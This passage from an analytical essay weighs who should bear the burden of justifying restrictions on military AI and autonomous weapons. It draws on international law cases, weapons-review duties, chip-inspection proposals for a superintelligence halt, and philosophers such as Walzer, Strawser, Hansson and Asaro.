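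The inspections in Iraq show that this danger is real. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons also learned about the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on those forces. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998. Scher and colleagues cite that bombing as a precedent for using force against a state that resists inspection, but a threatened state could just as reasonably see it as a warning about inspections.

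Their draft would expose Taiwan in a similar way. Each member would have to register the location, type and number of its covered chips and update the list every 90 days. The coalition's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both the United States and China. If Taiwan accepted the same duties, China would receive a list of the island's data centres, including any large ones that its air defences relied on. Ukraine would have to worry that China might share such a list with Russia.

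Inspections of the largest data centres would reveal little that satellites don't already show. Inspections of smaller military ones would expose more secrets, though technical methods could reduce this. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could check that an army had linked its chips with slow cables, without seeing what the software did. Chips could also have built-in devices that limit or report their use, but Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop ones that could resist tampering by a capable state.

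Until then, most verification would require on-site inspectors. If the inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. A country under attack could not safely switch off chips that helped run its air defences.

The article on the use of force would put Taiwan at even greater risk. China could claim to have credible evidence of banned work at a Taiwanese data centre and then attack the centre. The draft forbids using such an attack as a pretext for taking territory, and the coalition's leaders would review the attack afterwards. But China, as one of the two leaders, could probably block a finding against itself, and the other members would have promised not to retaliate against a "measured" attack.

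Taiwan could reasonably refuse the draft for this reason alone, even if it wanted a halt. It would have much less reason to refuse if any use of force required both American and Chinese consent, and if a neutral body kept the register of chips and told the two powers only whether Taiwan was complying. China might accept these changes if it feared superintelligence enough. It would learn less about Taiwan, but it would still have the assurance it needed that nobody there was building superintelligence.

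## Who has to justify a restriction

Nobody has shown whether drones that choose their own targets would make Ukrainians safer, or measured how far an American lead in AI deters China. When evidence like this is missing, the outcome of a dispute can depend entirely on who has to prove their case. A threatened state is free to build the weapon if supporters of a limit have to justify the limit, but has a reason to hold back if it has to justify building the weapon. The burden of justification therefore matters most where one of the five premises of the threatened state's argument is neither proved nor refuted.

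### What international law presumes

On 2 August 1926 the French steamship Lotus hit a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey could do so only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's World Court, sided with Turkey by its president's casting vote. The court held that "restrictions upon the independence of States" cannot be presumed.

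Under the Lotus principle, a state may do whatever no rule forbids. Serdy (2026) notes that the Lotus judgment now meets "near-universal disapproval", although he thinks the court decided the case correctly. He also warns against the common misreading that the absence of a ban creates a positive right to act or excuses a state that breaks another rule in the process. A threatened state can therefore point out that no treaty bans autonomous weapons, but it may not use one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

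The International Court of Justice (1986) applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined the country's ports, and one of its justifications was that Nicaragua had built up excessive armed forces. The court called this irrelevant, because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state itself has accepted. It said this holds "for all States without exception", so the principle applies equally to Russia and Ukraine.

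A state can accept such rules indirectly. A state that joins the United Nations agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so an arms embargo can bind a country that objects to it, as Bosnia did.

Threatened states usually cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under the article, a state must report its measures to the Security Council at once, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate to the attack.

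Article 51 does not mention any weapon. It provides only that nothing in the Charter impairs self-defence, so states can still give up particular weapons in other treaties. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may not use gas even if it is losing a defensive war. So although Article 51 is a good reason for Ukraine to fight, it is a weak reason for Ukraine to have any particular weapon.

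### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments objected to the word "permitted", because it implied that they had to find a rule in their favour. They wanted the Court to ask whether the law prohibited the weapons. The Court found that the burden of proof made no particular difference, because the nuclear states that took part accepted, or did not deny, that humanitarian law restricted them (International Court of Justice, 1996).

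The judges then found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them completely. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court also observed that a weapon needs no specific authorisation to be legal. States have made weapons illegal by prohibiting them.

The hardest paragraph passed by seven votes to seven, again on the president's casting vote. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but that the Court could not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The seven judges who voted against it disagreed with one another. Three had also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed, while Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge, argued that the Court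 should not have left the question open.

Neither side proved its case. Governments that defended limited nuclear strikes had not described the precise circumstances that would justify one, or shown that it would not lead to an all-out nuclear war. But the Court lacked the evidence to conclude that every possible use would be illegal. The question stayed open for lack of a rule about the burden of proof, which would have settled it.

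The opinion would give little help to a state that tried to use the same gap to justify autonomous weapons, because the Court left the question open only for nuclear weapons. The Court agreed unanimously that even those must be compatible with humanitarian law.

### Weapons reviews and the Martens clause

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places some of the burden on states that build weapons. It requires member states to review every new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state starts to study a weapon.

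Compliance is poor: the protocol has over 170 members, but Buchan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. Israel and the United States conduct them even though neither joined the protocol. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 binds non-members, while Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful weapons. Buchan argues that even non-members have a narrower duty to review a weapon before they field it, because every state must ensure respect for the law of war.

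AI makes these reviews harder. A lawyer has to understand how developers trained and tested a system, and even the developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) considers when a tool that keeps learning needs a new review. Ukraine, a party to the protocol, faces this question in practice because its developers can change a drone's software far faster than an older army could replace a missile.

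Even a thorough review does not give outsiders a justification, because the state examines its own weapon and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results.

The Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the Hague peace conference of 1899, covers weapons that no treaty mentions. It keeps soldiers and civilians under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, distinguished three ways of reading it in a post for the ICRC (2017):

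- On the narrow reading, which powerful states have tended to prefer, the clause only confirms that customary law still applies.
- On the moderate reading, it helps lawyers interpret existing treaties but cannot ban anything by itself.
- On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience can make a weapon illegal even if no treaty mentions it.

Human Rights Watch relies on the broad reading when it argues that the clause requires states to ban fully autonomous weapons. If that is right, a government that wants such a weapon has to show that the weapon is compatible with public conscience. But in 1996 the Court affirmed that the clause applied to nuclear weapons and still found no complete ban on them. The clause is therefore unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons without a treaty.

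### Where the law leaves the burden

A threatened state does not have to justify building an autonomous weapon to other governments. Anyone who says the law already bans the weapon has to identify the ban. The state has to satisfy itself that it can use the weapon lawfully, and it is responsible for any unlawful attack.

The Lotus principle does not settle who carries the moral burden, because it concerns whether a rule already exists, and supporters of a treaty are asking states to create one. Poison gas was also legal until states agreed to prohibit it, and its legality was never a good argument against the prohibition.

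The legal presumption also reflects who makes international law. States make it by consenting to it, and the people their weapons might hit by mistake have no say. A moral argument has to be justifiable to those people as well as to the citizens the weapon is meant to protect.

### Making those who ask for restraint justify it

A government collects taxes, drafts soldiers and forbids private armies, and in return it owes its citizens protection. Foreign campaigners and diplomats owe them much less, and will not be bombed if their advice is wrong. It seems reasonable that people who ask others to accept a danger should have to justify the request. A 2024 summary of governments' views, which the Secretary-General submitted to the UN General Assembly, includes the similar position that humanitarian concerns are "not by themselves sufficient" to justify restricting a weapon.

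The American political philosopher Michael Walzer took the duty to protect a community further than most. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund 2011) summarises his view that a nation fighting a just war may even attack enemy civilians if nothing else can avert an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Walzer's main example was Britain's bombing of German cities when it stood almost alone against the Nazis. He thought the exemption lapsed well before the bombing ended, because Britain was no longer close to defeat. If a state in such danger may break the most basic rule of war, a ban on one type of weapon used against soldiers seems easy to override.

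The comparison helps threatened states less than it appears to. Walzer's exemption is for a state that has no other way to survive, and the state must show this. It covers actions during the emergency, so it would not justify building a weapon ten years earlier in case one came. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer likewise put the burden of moral explanation on Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967 because it attacked first. He concluded that Israel could meet this burden because Egypt had massed troops on the border, closed a vital waterway and announced that it would destroy Israel if war came.

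Other philosophers reject the exemption. Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that leaders always have a morally better alternative to attacking civilians, and that this alternative is often better strategy too. Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether a society's enemies could invoke the same exemption. If they can, each side in a war may exempt itself.

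In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a ban on autonomous weapons without relying on an emergency. They argued that a ban might prevent some machine errors but might also prevent armies from developing automation that hits the right target more often. They also pointed out that a weapon that ignores civilians is much easier to build than a lawful one, so a law-abiding army may need fast automatic defences against it. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* adds that a ban is least likely to restrain the states most inclined to abuse the weapons, and gives those states an advantage.

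These are good reasons to require evidence from a ban's supporters. But anyone who predicts that automation will spare civilians should have to provide evidence too. Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza shows that an army can use a more capable tool and take less care. If only the ban's supporters have to provide evidence, people can accept the promised benefit without testing it.

Anderson (2017) asked why states urgently needed a treaty for weapons that were then hypothetical, when they showed little interest in one for cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. Those weapons are no longer hypothetical, since Russia's self-targeting drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. The comparison with cyber-weapons is still a fair challenge, but states' neglect of cyber-weapons does not justify neglecting self-targeting weapons too.

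### Strawser's duty to spare soldiers

In 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies sometimes have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. He reasoned that if a commander can achieve a just aim without exposing soldiers to a deadly risk, it is wrong to expose them. An officer with a working bomb-disposal robot should not send a person to defuse the bomb by hand, and likewise an air force should not risk a pilot where a remote aircraft would do the job equally well.

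On this view, a treaty that takes away a protective weapon requires a commander to endanger soldiers, so its supporters owe those soldiers an explanation. This applies strongly to Ukraine, where Russian forces hunt drone crews and AI guidance means far fewer flights are needed for each hit.

Strawser's argument, however, applies only if the war is just and the remote weapon does not make the army worse at fighting justly, for example by causing more civilian deaths. He was defending weapons that a person controls from a distance. A machine that chooses its own targets may protect its operator but still fail the second condition if it is worse than a pilot at recognising a wounded soldier or a farmer.

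### Making those who build justify it

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to have others expose them to danger. If a factory endangers its neighbours, the people running it have to justify this to them. Showing that the total benefits exceed the total harm is not enough, because one person's gain does not automatically cancel another's loss.

Taken strictly, such a right would forbid driving, because every driver endangers strangers. Hansson therefore accepts a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, but they all gain the freedom to travel. A Taiwanese family might likewise accept the danger from Taiwan's anti-ship drones because the drones also protect them. The drones endanger the crew of a neutral freighter in the strait without protecting them, so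 Taiwan owes that crew a much fuller justification, or precautions that remove most of the risk.

Sparrow has argued that autonomous weapons would make accidental war more likely and would violate the human rights of the soldiers they attack. He also argued that if a machine kills someone in a way that neither its programmer nor its commander could foresee, it may be unfair to blame either of them, and nobody can punish the machine. In his view, an army should not fight in a way that leaves nobody answerable for a death.

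Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, compared the decision to kill with a trial. A court cannot let a machine, however accurate, decide the verdict, because the accused is entitled to have a person weigh the case. Asaro argued that people likewise have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. Making the software more accurate would not resolve this objection, because he objects to the delegation itself.

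The comparison with a trial has limits. Soldiers under fire rarely deliberate about each person they shoot, and artillery gunners kill people they never see. A supporter of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a drone that examines its target is worse than a shell that does not. Asaro can answer that a person chose where and when the shell would land, but a commander who sends a drone into a small area for ten minutes has made much the same choice. Asaro's objection is stronger against weapons that roam widely for hours.

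A more serious difficulty is that going without military AI also exposes people to danger without their consent. The residents of Kherson never agreed to live within range of Russian drones, and a government that rejected a useful defence would leave them at greater risk. Many philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause lose their right not to be attacked. If so, Ukraine does not have to justify itself to an advancing Russian soldier in the way it does to a bystander. It would still have to justify the risk it imposes on civilians, people in other countries and Russian soldiers who have surrendered.

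### Dobos on whether armed forces need a justification

Most writing about the ethics of war is about when and how a state may fight. In *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020), the Australian philosopher Ned Dobos argued that a state should first have to justify maintaining armed forces at all, since they cause harm and create risks even in peacetime. Military training can damage the people who go through it. An army can overthrow its own government, alarm a neighbour into attacking, or tempt leaders into wars they would otherwise avoid. It can also spread military values into civilian life.

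If Dobos is right, a government cannot justify a new weapon just by saying it is needed for defence, because that need is one of the things the government has to show. His argument is most persuasive for a country without a likely attacker. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has kept its independence, though its allies have also helped.

The argument is much weaker for Ukraine, which would probably have lost its capital in 2022 without an army. But it still applies to weapons kept after a war. Software that can search for and kill people could let a later government repress its own citizens with fewer willing soldiers than it would need now. A government at war can reasonably postpone deciding what to do with such weapons afterward, but it should decide before they become a permanent part of its forces.

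### Letting the burden grow with the stakes

Always putting the burden of proof on the same side leads to odd results. It would mean demanding as much evidence for a rule that drones must have an off switch as for a ban on all military AI, or treating a navigation program like a nuclear warhead. Courts already vary the standard of proof. A civil claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because a wrongful conviction does more damage than a wrong civil judgment.

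A short calculation shows how this could work for weapons. Suppose a restriction is certain to cost some lives, and would prevent a much larger number of deaths if the fears about the weapon are correct. It saves lives on average if

chance that the fears are correct > deaths the restriction causes ÷ deaths it would prevent

| Deaths the restriction causes | Chance needed if it could prevent 1,000 deaths | Chance needed if it could prevent 100,000 deaths |
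|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.5% |

The more a restriction burdens a state, and the less dangerous the weapon is, the more evidence the restriction needs. This is partly why a rule that ships must be able to recall their drones is easier to defend than a rule against carrying drones at all.

The method gives a clear answer only when people roughly agree on the numbers. With the most powerful weapons, both numbers may be very large. A nuclear arsenal could destroy a neighbour, but a country that gives one up could cease to exist. Both sides then have more to justify, and the ratio may not favour either. The International Court of Justice faced this difficulty in 1996, when it could not determine from the law and facts before it whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake. The method therefore also needs a rule for cases where the two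 risks are about equal.

The argument also reduces every objection to a number of deaths. Sparrow and Asaro would reply that the way a soldier is killed can wrong him, even if fewer people die overall. People who accept this will want some limits to hold even when lifting them would reduce deaths.

### Requiring those who ask to offer a substitute

Latvia argued that other countries could withhold weapons from Bosnia only if they defended it, and the same argument applies to a treaty restricting a weapon. If the treaty's supporters replace the protection the weapon would have given, a threatened state no longer has to choose between protecting its own people and sparing the people the weapon might harm. The supporters also show that they are willing to bear the burden of the restraint they recommend.

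A substitute can be another weapon, such as the missiles and sea mines Taiwan would need in place of autonomous drones, or a promise of defence the state has good reason to trust. It can also be a matching limit on the adversary, though that is hard to obtain at present. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026.

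Requiring people who ask for a restriction to offer a substitute can be unfair to those who have nothing to offer. A Palestinian family has no missiles to give Israel in return for more careful targeting, and nobody should have to bargain with an army to stop it from killing civilians unlawfully. A strict requirement would also reward threats, since a government could announce a dangerous weapon in order to get something for giving it up.

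These objections suggest a narrower rule, under which supporters of a restriction must offer a substitute for protection that the state could have provided lawfully, but not for advantages that depend on illegal attacks. Rich and well-armed governments that support a treaty should carry most of this duty. A small country without an army can still give good reasons for a ban, and its inability to supply air defences does not weaken them.

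### An autonomous weapon aimed at soldiers

Suppose a country expects an invasion and has too few soldiers to hold its border. It wants 5,000 loitering munitions that search for people on their own and attack those they classify as enemy soldiers. The Red Cross proposal would ban these weapons, and the Geneva draft would allow them if they could comply with the law of war. Nobody has measured how much more protection they would give than the piloted drones the country already has, or how reliably they would recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

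If the burden of proof falls on those who ask for restraint, they have to show that piloted drones would protect the country nearly as well, or that the new weapon would do enough harm to outweigh the difference. They can point to the difficulty of recognising surrender, but they cannot prove how often the software would fail, so the country may go ahead. Strawser's principle gives it another reason to do so, since each piloted drone needs a crew that the invader can kill. Anderson and Waxman expected many early autonomous weapons to attack other machines or to operate where there were few civilians. These are their most reassuring examples, but they do not help the country's case much, because its weapon has to judge people.

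The country could also appeal to supreme emergency. The appeal would be premature before an invasion, and it would still fail after one as long as piloted drones could prevent defeat. It would be much stronger if the country were running out of operators and conquest meant mass killing.

The result is the opposite if the builder has the burden of proof. Before deploying the munitions, the government would have to show that they will not attack people who are surrendering and that civilians have left the area. It cannot show this without test results, so it should wait. Asaro would object even to munitions that passed every test. Dobos's challenge adds little here, because the country clearly needs armed forces, but it would support an obligation to dismantle the munitions after the war.

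To apply the sliding scale, the country needs estimates, and the ones used here are invented. The chance of invasion is 50 percent. If the country is invaded, the munitions would save 2,000 more of its people than piloted drones alone would, and would kill 200 people by mistake. Given the chance of invasion, the munitions would on average save 1,000 lives and take 100.

A complete ban would therefore result in a net loss of 900 lives. Suppose the designs might also spread to armed groups elsewhere, who would kill 10,000 people with them. The ban would then save lives overall only if it reduced the chance of that spread by more than nine percentage points. A ban on one small country would be unlikely to do that while larger states kept developing similar weapons, but a treaty that included the main exporters might.

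By contrast, limits on use can be justified without any assumption about armed groups. Suppose the country could use the munitions only in an evacuated strip along the border, for an hour at a time, with an operator able to recall them while the radio link lasted. If these limits reduced the expected number of lives saved from 1,000 to 960 but prevented 80 of the 100 mistaken deaths, the country should accept them even if its enemy did not.

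If those who ask for a ban must also offer a substitute, they would have to replace protection that would save 1,000 lives. Allies could supply more piloted drones, train operators abroad and build relay stations that let crews work further from the front. The country could test this help before it gave anything up. If the help worked, the country would have little case left for the new munitions. If the allies promised only to consult, the country would have good reason to refuse the ban, but not the limits on use.

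The fairest arrangement divides the burden of proof according to who can obtain the evidence. The government controls the munitions and can test them with volunteers who pretend to surrender, so it should have to show the munitions' error rate. Supporters of a ban should have to show that it would reduce harm elsewhere and that the country has another way to defend itself. If neither side can produce the evidence in time, the country could build and store the munitions but use them only within the strict limits.

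The government also has to justify itself to someone other than its own officials. Sparrow proposes that public conscience should mean the conclusions of an open debate in which people have to give one another reasons, rather than the results of an opinion poll. But publishing every test result would help an invader learn how to deceive the munitions. The country could instead let experts from several other states, including at least one that supports the ban, examine the results in confidence and publish their conclusion.
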